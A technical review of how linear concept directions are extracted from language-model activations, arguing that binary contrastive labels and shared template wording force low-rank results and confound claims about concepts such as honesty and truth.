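# Low-rank structure in contrastive datasets as a confound for linear concept directions and steering

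## How concept directions are extracted and what is claimed for them

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Researchers often report that a familiar concept corresponds to a single direction in the space of these numbers, meaning that the model's internal state lies further along that direction when the concept is present. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) reported such a direction for honesty, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported one for the truth of factual statements. Arditi and colleagues reported one for the refusal of harmful requests, and Tigges and colleagues reported one for sentiment. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method on a larger scale, extracting directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from about two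 million synthetic stories that cost roughly $500 to generate.

This work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal states. The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers every feature a network uses, and a weak version, which covers only some.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted two new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A large share of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a linear method and does not test it. The survey also points out that the weak version, which claims only that some concepts are represented linearly, is very hard to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those concepts.

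Nearly all of these concept directions come from contrasting two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without it. Because the sets differ in one respect, the data is simple, and part of the simplicity that researchers find in the model may come from the data.

### From prompt to activation

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 in Qwen3-8B. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

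No coordinate of the residual stream is special, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust every layer's weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may combine all the coordinates.

Take an invented pair of prompts:

- "Answer as an honest person would. Did you read the report?"
- "Answer as a dishonest person would. Did you read the report?"

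In an imaginary model whose activations have only three dimensions, the activation at the last token in a middle layer might be (5, 2, 4) for the honest prompt and (2, 1, 4) for the dishonest prompt. The pair difference is the first minus the second, (3, 1, 0). The third coordinate, which might reflect the topic of the question, is the same for both prompts and cancels, which is the reason for using pairs.

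The subtraction keeps all the differences between the two prompts and cannot separate them. The prompts differ in the instruction to lie, but also in the word "dishonest", which has a negative tone and may take up more tokens.

The researcher also has to choose which token positions to take activations from. Zou and colleagues use the last token by default, while Scherbakov and colleagues average over all the tokens of a story after the first fifty. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, compared the last token of the prompt with an average over the model's response and found that the geometry of the pair differences differed substantially between the two.

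### Three ways to extract a direction

The commonest method is the difference of means. Write $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for the activations on the positive and negative members of pair $i$, and $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ for the pair difference. With $n$ pairs, the direction is

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i ,$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of the two classes. Suppose that a second invented pair, built on another question, has the difference (3, −1, 0). The average of the two differences is (3, 0, 0).

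Another method takes the first principal component of the pair differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Formally it is the unit vector $u$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u\cdot(d_i-\bar d)\right)^2 ,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the vectors entered. Subtracting that average, a step called centring, has a consequence that is easy to miss. In the example it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the first principal component is (0, 1, 0). This is the direction in which the two pairs disagree, at right angles to the difference of means. Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by flipping the sign of every other difference before the analysis. The entries become (−3, −1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), their average is (0, −1, 0), and the component comes out as (1, 0, 0). A principal component also has no preferred sign. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of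 Code Correctness* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a majority vote over labelled examples on which end of the line means "more of the concept".

A linear probe is a classifier fitted to predict the label from the activation. In its usual form, logistic regression, it sets

$$P(\text{positive}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that make the correct labels most probable, and $w$ then serves as the concept direction.

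Probe weights and differences of means can point in different directions even when the data are clean. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first equals the honesty of the prompt, $t$, which is 1 or −1. The second equals $t + f$, where $f$ is an unrelated feature, such as politeness, that varies widely. Going from dishonest to honest prompts moves the average activation by (2, 2), so the difference of means points along (1, 1). For a probe that already uses the first coordinate, the second only adds noise from politeness, so the probe's weights point along (1, 0), 45 degrees away from the difference of means.

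*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows terms from neuroimaging for this distinction. It calls the probe a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means for much the same reason. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) treat the two as different kinds of mathematical object. Stretching one coordinate of the activation space tenfold makes that coordinate of the difference of means ten times larger, while the matching probe weight must become ten times smaller to give the same readout. Both are stored as lists of the same length, but a small angle between them is meaningful only once a researcher has chosen how to measure angles.

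### Steering and directional ablation

A direction extracted in any of these ways can be used to change what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

In the toy model, steering the dishonest activation (2, 1, 4) by the difference of means (3, 0, 0) with $\alpha = 1$ gives (5, 1, 4). Robertson and colleagues call this rank-1 steering because it uses a single vector. The coefficient $\alpha$ and the layer both need tuning, and each search in their experiments tried fifty combinations of the two.

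Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction. With $\hat v = v/\lVert v\rVert$, the same direction scaled to length one,

$$h' = h - (\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v .$$

The dishonest activation becomes (0, 1, 4). The length and sign of $v$ affect steering but not this operation. Yao and colleagues note that Arditi and colleagues use the same refusal vector for both operations and report both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both operations are sound, but they test somewhat different properties of the vector.

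### Rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions needed to build all of its rows. Stack three pair differences as rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0\\6&2&0\\-3&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row of the matrix is a multiple of (3, 1, 0), so the rank is one. Replacing the last row with (3, −1, 0) would raise the rank to two, because that row is not a multiple of (3, 1, 0). Real activations always contain some noise, so the exact rank is usually as high as the size of the matrix allows, and researchers speak of approximate rank instead. If the last row were (−3, −1.01, 0), the exact rank would be two, but the matrix could be treated as rank one for most practical purposes.

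The differences for the two invented honesty pairs, (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), form a matrix of rank two. Averaging them gives the single vector (3, 0, 0), which doesn't show that the differences also varied along a second dimension.

### Four claims in one phrase

The sentence "the model has an honesty direction" can carry four different claims:

1. Decodability: a linear readout of the activations predicts whether the input is honest or dishonest.
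2. One-dimensionality: the model's representation of honesty occupies a single dimension.
3. Use: the model's own computation depends on that dimension when it produces its output.
4. Specificity: the dimension carries honesty and not something that merely goes along with honesty in the data.

Decodability is the easiest to establish, and it is always relative to a setting. Lee and colleagues call a feature decodable, for a given model, layer and distribution of inputs, if some linear map predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance. The choice of feature alone can determine whether decoding succeeds. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy at distinguishing black stones from white ones, but 99 percent at distinguishing "my" stones from "yours". A probe can also score well by memorizing which words occur, as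 *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes.

Good separation also does not single out one direction. Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors from only eight stories per class and tested them on other stories. The median AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, was between 0.81 and 0.93. Yet two vectors built independently in this way had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Much of that disagreement is presumably sampling noise, since the similarity rose above 0.9 with 128 stories per class, but a vector can still separate examples well when most of it is noise.

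A feature can be linear, meaning that it adds and scales as linear algebra requires, and still take up several dimensions. Linearity and one-dimensionality often occur together, and Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that an influential earlier definition had conflated them. The standard example is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and a circle needs two dimensions. A researcher who contrasts prompts about Monday with prompts about Thursday will still get a single vector, which runs straight from one point on the circle to the other and separates the two days very well. Olah describes this more favorably, noting that a single property chosen in advance still corresponds to a direction, even inside a feature with more dimensions.

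*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the one-dimensional expectation in testable form for prompts framed as reasoning versus factual recall. Under this expectation, the activation's projection onto one direction should rise or fall steadily with the property. A dataset with two classes tests this only weakly because it has no intermediate cases that could lie off the line.

Showing that a model uses a direction requires intervention. Zou and colleagues list four grades of evidence: correlation, manipulation (stimulate or suppress the direction and observe the output), termination (remove it and measure what the model loses) and recovery (put it back and see what returns). A probe can provide only the first. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much what a probe reads can differ from what the model uses. They took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct,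 in a task where the prompt tells the model to answer falsely, and split the activations into thousands of learned components. They then ranked the components by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responds to them. The top 100 components in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

Removing components that appeared high on both lists flipped the model's answer in 13 to 27 percent of cases, depending on how many were removed. Removing components high only on the probe's list flipped it in 6 percent of cases, and removing random ones in 1 percent. When Tiwari and colleagues built the rankings on half of the data and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12 percent for components high on both lists and 8.5 percent for those high only on the probe's. Probe alignment is therefore evidently of some use in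 identifying what the model uses.

Researchers disagree about how much a successful steering experiment proves. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a straight line approximates badly. Robertson and colleagues answer that a useful single direction often exists and that the hard part is finding the right layer and coefficient. Even if they are right, a vector that works after such a search shows that the model can be steered along that direction, but not whether other directions would have worked as well.

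The claim that is easiest to take for granted is that a direction is specific to the concept it is named after. Marks and Tegmark questioned this for earlier truth probes, which might have picked up features that only correlate with truth in their training data. The name of the concept can hide the problem. Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes, but statements on which the model's beliefs are all correct cannot separate the two. Scherbakov and colleagues define a direction by both the concept and its chosen opposite, because honesty against deception and honesty against tact may well give different vectors.

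Interventions also do not show that a direction is specific to the intended concept. In the invented pair, a direction for "the prompt asks me to play a bad character" would separate the two prompts perfectly, and adding it would probably make the model lie more. It would therefore meet both the decodability and use criteria for an honesty direction.

### The confound

Researchers may attribute to the model a simplicity that comes from the data used to find the direction. Sorting prompts into two classes and subtracting one class's average activation from the other's gives one vector, whatever the model does internally. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) proves a version of this for conceptors, matrices that act as soft filters on activation space. A conceptor fitted only to the two class averages keeps a single axis, the line between them. A conceptor fitted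 to all the examples keeps more axes, unless all the variation within each class lies along that line.

Templates strengthen the effect. If every pair swaps "honest" for "dishonest" in the same position, the pair differences will tend to share whatever that swap contributes, so they will look consistent even if the model has no unified representation of honesty.

This problem appears to affect some published results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published probe results with what can be predicted from the input text alone. The text largely accounted for some results, such as those for user attributes in role-played conversations, but not for others, including those for truth probes that transfer across datasets. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that when one class has far fewer examples than the other, the difference of means gets noisier as the number of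 dimensions grows. Larger models then score lower, which looks like a scaling law. The paper presents this as a hazard to check for and does not claim that it explains any published trend.

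## What the labels determine before any model is examined

A two-class dataset yields a single direction because of the arithmetic of fitting, whether the activations represent honesty in one dimension, in fifty or not at all.

### The rank of a fitted readout

Take $n$ examples and stack their activations as the rows of a matrix $X$. Stack their targets as the rows of a second matrix $Y$, with one column for each quantity to predict, and subtract from every column its own average. Linear regression looks for the weights $W$ that bring $XW$ as close as possible to $Y$ in squared error. At the best fit, the remaining errors have no correlation with any coordinate of the activations:

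$$X^\top (Y - XW) = 0 .$$

Solving for $W$ gives

$$W = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y = \Sigma_{hh}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{hy},$$

where $\Sigma_{hh}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma_{hy}$ is the covariance between activations and targets. (When the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse and the argument still goes through.)

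Each row of $X^\top Y$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $Y$, so it cannot contain a direction that $Y$ lacks. Multiplying by the inverse covariance mixes those rows again and cannot add any either. Therefore

$$\operatorname{rank}(W) \le \operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_{hy}) \le \operatorname{rank}(Y).$$

For honest against dishonest prompts, $Y$ is a single column and the rank is one. The rank is still one if the label is coded as two columns, one marking honest prompts and the other dishonest ones, because the two columns add up to one in every row and so are negatives of each other after centring. With $K$ classes, the $K$ columns add up to zero after centring, so the last column is determined by the rest and at most $K-1$ directions remain.

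The difference of means falls under the same bound. If the label is 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the examples is positive, then

$$\Sigma_{hy} = p(1-p)\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-) = p(1-p)\,v ,$$

so the covariance with the label is the difference of means $v$ times a number. The least-squares probe $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma_{hh}^{-1}v$. In the earlier example of honesty and politeness, multiplying by the inverse covariance is what turns the difference of means, (1, 1), into the probe direction, (1, 0). Logistic regression does not have this closed form, but with two classes it also has a single weight vector.

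The bound does not apply to the first principal component of the pair differences, because these differences can have any rank up to the number of pairs. A researcher who keeps only the first component still gets just one vector.

These limits apply to the readout and don't determine what the model itself represents. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) makes the same distinction for networks whose internal state feeds a linear layer that predicts a set of targets. In a synthetic test, the rank that training produced in the internal state rose with the state's width, then levelled off at the rank of the targets. But the paper notes that such a ceiling depends on the empirical premise that the network has learned nothing along the unsupervised directions, and it tests this premise with controls such as shuffled targets. There is little reason to accept the premise for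 a language model trained on text without the researcher's honesty labels.

More classes make the bound less restrictive. Labels for the seven days of the week allow up to six directions, so finding a circle that spans only two is a discovery about the model. Finding a single direction by contrasting Monday with Thursday is not, because two labels allow only one.

### Erasing a binary label with one projection

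With two classes, the labels also largely determine how many directions must be removed before the concept is no longer readable, a number that a researcher might hope to use as a measure of the concept's dimension.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) call a label linearly guarded when no linear predictor does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy. They prove that this happens exactly when all classes have the same average activation.

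The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class average. For a convex loss, the average loss over the class is at least as large as the loss at that average output. So if the class averages are equal, no linear predictor can do better than one that gives every example the same output. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight along their difference gives a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant guess.

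Removing a label's linear information means making the class averages equal. With two classes, the averages differ by one vector, and projecting out that vector makes them equal. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed this method, called mean projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, using $n-1$ projections for $n$ classes. The argument does not depend on how many dimensions carry the concept.

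Many maps equalize the averages, and LEACE (short for least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. With a binary label its formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot v}\,v ,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. It reads the label off with the probe $w$ and subtracts the result along the difference of means $v$.

The politeness example, with $z$ now standing for honesty and the activation written as $(z, z+f)$, shows what each choice of vector does.

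| Operation | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|
| LEACE | $(0,\ f)$ |
| Directional ablation of the difference of means, (1, 1) | $(-f/2,\ f/2)$ |
| Directional ablation of the probe direction, (1, 0) | $(0,\ z+f)$ |

LEACE removes honesty and leaves politeness unchanged. Ablating the difference of means also removes honesty, but it disturbs politeness. Ablating the probe direction leaves honesty readable in the second coordinate, where politeness acts as noise. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering used to delete a concept coincides with LEACE when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance. In that case, $w$ and $v$ point the same way.

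The guarantee covers convex losses but not classification accuracy. Suppose 90 percent of positive examples sit at +1 on a line and 10 percent at −9, while 90 percent of negative examples sit at −1 and 10 percent at +9. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression gives position no weight, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90 percent of the examples correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues illustrate similar cases, where a few outliers pull the mean away from most of the class. They propose a projection based on a multidimensional median, which resists outliers but requires too much computation in high dimensions. In their experiments on word embeddings, ordinary mean projection was enough.

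### A concept in two dimensions that one projection hides

The forum post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* found this result with truth probes fitted by contrast-consistent search, a method that uses no labels and instead requires the probabilities for "yes" and "no" to be consistent with each other. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, the post found at least 20 mutually orthogonal probes whose accuracy declined only slightly from the first to the last. Ablating the original probe's direction lowered the accuracy of a refitted probe from 92 to 91 percent. Ablating the difference of means lowered accuracy to about 50 percent for both unsupervised and supervised probes.

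The post concluded that a single direction contains all the linearly available information about truth. A developer of contrast-consistent search replied that the result suggested there was "functionally one truth-like feature". Another reader objected that it might be "more a fact about linear algebra" than about language models. That reader generated artificial points with two independent dimensions, each predictive of the label. After the reader removed the difference-of-means direction, no linear classifier did well.

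LEACE shows that the objector was largely right. Apart from outliers, the drop to chance had to happen, however the model represented truth. A further comment gave the general rule that if a feature is a linear function of the activation with weights $w$, projecting out $\Sigma_{hh}w$ prevents linear regression from reading it. For a least-squares probe, $\Sigma_{hh}w$ is again the direction of the difference of means.

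A concept can be erased successfully without being one-dimensional, as a small example shows. Let a concept $z$ be 1 or −1. In context A, such as questions about history, the model writes the concept on the first axis, so the activation is $(z, 0)$. In context B, such as questions about medicine, it writes the concept on the second axis, so the activation is $(0, z)$. Both contexts and both values occur equally often.

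The average positive activation is (½, ½) and the average negative one is (−½, −½), so the difference of means is (1, 1). Projecting it out subtracts $(z/2, z/2)$ from every activation:

| Context | $z$ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | (1, 0) | (½, −½) |
| A | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−½, ½) |
| B | +1 | (0, 1) | (−½, ½) |
| B | −1 | (0, −1) | (½, −½) |

After the projection, each of the two remaining points contains one positive and one negative case, so no classifier that pools the contexts can beat chance. The sign of the first coordinate still gives $z$ without error within context A, and the opposite sign does within context B, so a model that also represents the context can still use the concept.

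This concept moves the activation along two independent axes, but it would pass the usual checks for a single direction. Before the projection, the readout (1, 1) returns exactly $z$ in both contexts, so a probe would have perfect accuracy and would transfer between them. Removing one direction would bring the pooled probe to chance. With $m$ contexts and $m$ axes, removing one direction is still enough to do this, but it leaves a share $1-1/m$ of the concept's squared length within each context, or 90 percent for ten contexts.

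He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If the data are split into two groups, and the covariances between activation and label in the two groups are nonzero and not parallel, LEACE fitted to the pooled data leaves the label linearly readable in at least one group. If the label and the grouping are also correlated, some leakage within groups is unavoidable unless the erasure destroys the linear signal for the grouping too.

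One test of the leakage in image models used 19,237 chest radiographs. The erased label was the presence of a chest tube, and the images were grouped by whether the patient had been diagnosed with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a linear probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On held-out patients with the same diagnosis, a linear classifier reached 0.61 and the best available classifier, which could be nonlinear, reached 0.77. The corresponding scores before erasure were 0.82 and 0.87.

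Part of the linear remainder came from fitting the eraser on one sample and applying it to another. When He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same embeddings they then attacked, the linear scores within the two diagnosis groups fell to 0.56 and 0.53. Context-dependent directions were therefore present but weak in these embeddings, as measured by a linear classifier. These figures may understate the effect because the linear classifier in their main test applied one direction to both groups. Such a classifier would score at chance on the two-context example, where A and B need opposite signs.

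### Why repeated probe removal gives a different number

The 20 orthogonal truth probes and the single mean-difference direction came from the same activations. The counts differ because the two procedures remove different vectors.

Iterative nullspace projection fits a linear classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats on what remains until classification fails. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), who introduced the method in *Null It Out*, noted that removing one classifier's direction usually isn't enough, because several directions can partly capture the same label. A direction can separate the classes well without containing everything that other classifiers could use. Jiang (2026) gives a simple example in *Refit the Probe*, an activation that stores the label twice, as $(z, z)$. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies perfectly, but after that coordinate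 is set to zero, a new probe can still classify perfectly from $(0, z)$.

Jiang tested this in small sequence models trained to track, for example, the nesting depth of brackets or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang deleted all $K-1$ directions of a $K$-class probe. The bound of $K-1$ limits how many directions a probe has, but deleting those directions does not necessarily delete the concept.

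The number of dimensions removed can differ widely between methods. On word embeddings, Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed one mean projection to prevent linear classifiers from recovering gender, while the iterative method needed 10 to 15 projections. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, with 18 possible tags, from the language model BERT. LEACE lowered the rank of the activations by 17, which is $K-1$, the limit for any model. Twenty rounds of iterative removal lowered it by 360, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

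*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the larger number depends on the coordinates, so it can't be taken as the concept's true dimension. In the politeness example, the activation is $(z, z+f)$ and the first probe direction is (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves $(0, z+f)$, which still depends on $z$, so a second removal is necessary. Subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives $(z, f)$, a reversible change that loses no information. The probe direction is again (1, 0), but removing it now leaves $(0, f)$, so the count is one.

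Jin and colleagues prove the same jump from one to two for a label derived from a normally distributed variable, even though removing one suitable direction is always enough. In an eight-dimensional simulation of a concept that needs two dimensions, iterative removal gave a count of two in the original coordinates. Under each of 200 reversible distortions of those coordinates, the count rose to eight, the whole space. Using the data's covariance to define right angles restored the count to two each time, though Jin and colleagues warn against treating covariance as the only correct choice.

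Practical stopping rules weaken this result but do not eliminate it. With 4,000 examples and a stopping rule taken from a study of video models, a mild distortion left the count at one, while a stronger one raised it to an average of 5.75, even with counts capped at eight.

The table sets both counts against the number of independent directions along which the concept actually moves the activation.

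| Activation | Directions the concept moves it in | Mean-difference removals | Probe removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(z, f)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(z, z+f)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(z, 0)$ in context A, $(0, z)$ in context B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Mean-difference removal gives a count of one dimension in every row because the label is binary. Probe removal gives too high a count in one row and too low a count in another. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found that one mean projection followed by random projections reproduced the side effects of iterative removal on word similarity and bias scores. Many of the extra directions removed by the iterative method therefore probably had little to do with gender. Any method for counting the dimensions of a concept such as answer correctness has to avoid these problems.

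### Wording that every pair shares

The labels limit how many directions a fit returns, and the prompts influence where the direction points. Suppose that every pair difference is the sum of three parts:

$$d_i = c + t + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $c$ is the shift due to the concept and has length 1. The shift $t$ comes from the wording that distinguishes the two halves of the template, has length 3 and lies at right angles to $c$. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ differs from pair to pair and averages to zero. As the number of pairs grows, the noise cancels and the difference of means approaches $c+t$, whose cosine with the concept shift is

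$$\frac{c\cdot(c+t)}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert c+t\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9}} \approx 0.32 .$$

That corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees. Adding more pairs cannot improve it, because the wording shift is the same in every pair.

They do make the direction more reproducible, which can mislead. If the noise in each pair has length 10 and is spread over thousands of dimensions, two researchers who build directions from separate sets of pairs with the same template would see roughly the following.

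| Pairs | Cosine with the concept shift | Cosine between the two researchers' directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.99 |

Scherbakov and colleagues found that independently built directions agreed when they used larger numbers of stories. Such agreement is good evidence that sampling noise is gone, but it cannot show that the shared direction represents the concept.

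The wording shift also makes the pair differences look one-dimensional. If the noise has length 1 instead of 10, about 91 percent of the total squared length of the differences lies along the single direction $c+t$. A researcher could report that one component explains nearly all the variation, even though the concept contributes only a tenth of that component. The wording shift would still account for more than 80 percent of the squared length even if the concept shift pointed in a different direction in every pair, and the average difference would then approach $t$.

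The direction also separates held-out pairs from the same template well, because they contain the same wording shift, so testing on them does not reveal the problem. On text that expresses the concept without the template's wording, the gap between the two classes along this direction would shrink from 3.16 to 0.32.

Adding templates can reduce the effect of wording, which adding pairs to existing templates does not. If $m$ templates have unrelated wording shifts of length 3, their average has length $3/\sqrt{m}$, and the cosine with the concept shift rises to $1/\sqrt{1+9/m}$. This gives 0.71 for nine templates and 0.89 for 36. The improvement is smaller if the shifts have something in common. For example, if every template includes the word "dishonest" or "deceptive", the negative tone of those words is common to all the shifts and does not average out.

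### Random labels and held-out data

The rank argument also holds for random labels, which limits what it can show about a concept. If "honest" and "dishonest" are assigned to the prompts by coin toss, the two groups will still have slightly different average activations. Scaled to length one, the difference of means looks like any other concept direction. A probe fitted to the random labels also has one weight vector, and with 500 examples and 4,000 dimensions it can usually classify every training example correctly, because there are enough dimensions to fit any labelling. Projecting out the difference of means then guards the random label perfectly on the same data.

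On new examples the probe fails. Its score is independent of the label, and as He and colleagues note, the expected AUROC of such a score is 0.5 however unequal the class sizes. Labels of low rank guarantee a fit of low rank, and they guarantee nothing about prediction on data that the fit has not used. When a truth probe predicts truth on held-out statements, the activations must contain something that goes with truth, and rank alone cannot explain that away. (The directions that scrambled labels produce are still useful as a comparison for steering, where how closely they align with the real direction becomes important.)

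Erasure results need the same care. A probe score of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE follows from the formula, and Jin and colleagues treat it only as a check that the algebra was done correctly. In a second test by He and colleagues, on face photographs, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new images after erasure.

Even on held-out data, 50 percent accuracy is not always the right baseline. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that untrained probes with random directions averaged 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets. Each probe was scored with whichever sign gave the higher accuracy, which explains some of the excess over 50 percent. The rest suggests that the two classes differed along many directions.

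### Does the architecture favor linear concepts?

One reason to expect linear structure does not depend on the dataset. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that this structure follows from how a transformer, the standard design for language models, moves information. An attention head copies information between token positions through a matrix multiplication, and the final layer uses another to turn the last activation into a score for every possible next token. Both steps are linear, so a feature that passes through them has to be available to a linear readout.

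The central theorem applies to a linear interface that reads a feature from a representation $h$ as $w\cdot h$, where the result depends only on the feature's value. If two contexts have the same feature value, their representations can differ only in directions orthogonal to $w$. The information the interface uses therefore lies in the same subspace for all contexts.

The theorem assumes that one linear readout recovers the feature in every context. Whether this holds for a particular concept is an empirical question, and a probe that works across varied held-out data is evidence that it does. To that extent the argument supports published concept directions, because it explains why a model would keep information in a form its later layers can read linearly.

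Saurez and colleagues give much less support for one-dimensionality. To show that a feature with two values occupies one dimension, they average the activations for each of $K$ values and observe that the $K$ averages span at most $K-1$ dimensions. The labels impose this same limit on any fit, and with $K=2$ it gives one dimension for any model. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that they do not establish when the subspace is a single direction and when it has more dimensions.

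The two-context example meets the theorem's condition because the readout (1, 1) recovers $z$ in both contexts. The concept still lies along two axes, so another attention head could read only the first axis and respond to the concept only in context A. The theorem also applies to both $t$ and $c$ in the template example, because linear interfaces transmit wording as readily as honesty.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem on this question. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 percent. Some training runs produced the circular arrangement of numbers that earlier work had found in models of modular arithmetic, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded.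 A network can therefore solve its task without linearly readable activations, so a linear probe's success on held-out data is a real finding about the network. The experiment shows that a nonlinear output layer permits other arrangements, but not that a linear one would have forced the circular arrangement.

Another of their tests involves no fitting to labelled examples. It uses the activation for a class name, such as "France", as a direction for classifying phrases that describe the class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B this identified the right country among five in 83 percent of cases, the right animal class among six in 84 percent, and the right emotion among six in 52 percent. These scores come from the best attention head for each task, so selection has raised them somewhat. The much smaller GPT-2 reached 25 percent on the animal classes,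 where guessing would give 17 percent.

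## Baselines from text alone and from untrained networks

A probe can score well on held-out examples because the wording of the input reveals the label, in which case a simple text classifier would score well too. A probe trained on a network with random weights may also reach part of the score. These baselines measure how much of the score is achievable without the trained model.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used an early baseline to check whether a flexible probe could learn a task on its own. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing the labels. If it does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, memorization may also explain the real score.

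Training a probe on meaningless labels doesn't show how well meaningful labels can be predicted from the text alone. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports both a shuffled-label baseline and a text-only baseline for a probe that sorts descriptions into ten emotions. The probe was right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. After training on shuffled labels it scored 10.6 percent, so the original score reflects a real link between activations and emotions. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts scored 54.6 percent. Word counts were therefore enough for 44.6 of the 53.6 points by which the probe beat guessing.

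This second baseline measures how well a concept can be detected from text alone, which varies a good deal between concepts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes that detect sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear. Word counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found a wider gap, with 0.83 for word counts and 0.97 for a method that uses activations. It attributed the gap to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning word counts miss.

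The floor also depends on how much data the text classifier is trained on. For toxicity, the floor in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* was 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000. A researcher who trains the text classifier on too few examples will credit the model with performance that the text alone could have supplied.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

*How High Is 0.6?* turns this comparison into a scale. Let $T$ be the target, $I$ the full input to the model and $O$ a restricted description of that input, such as the letter sequences in a name. The two reference points are the shares of the target's variance that the best possible predictor could explain from each:

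$$F=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(T-\hat T_O)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)},\qquad C=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(T-\hat T_I)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)} .$$

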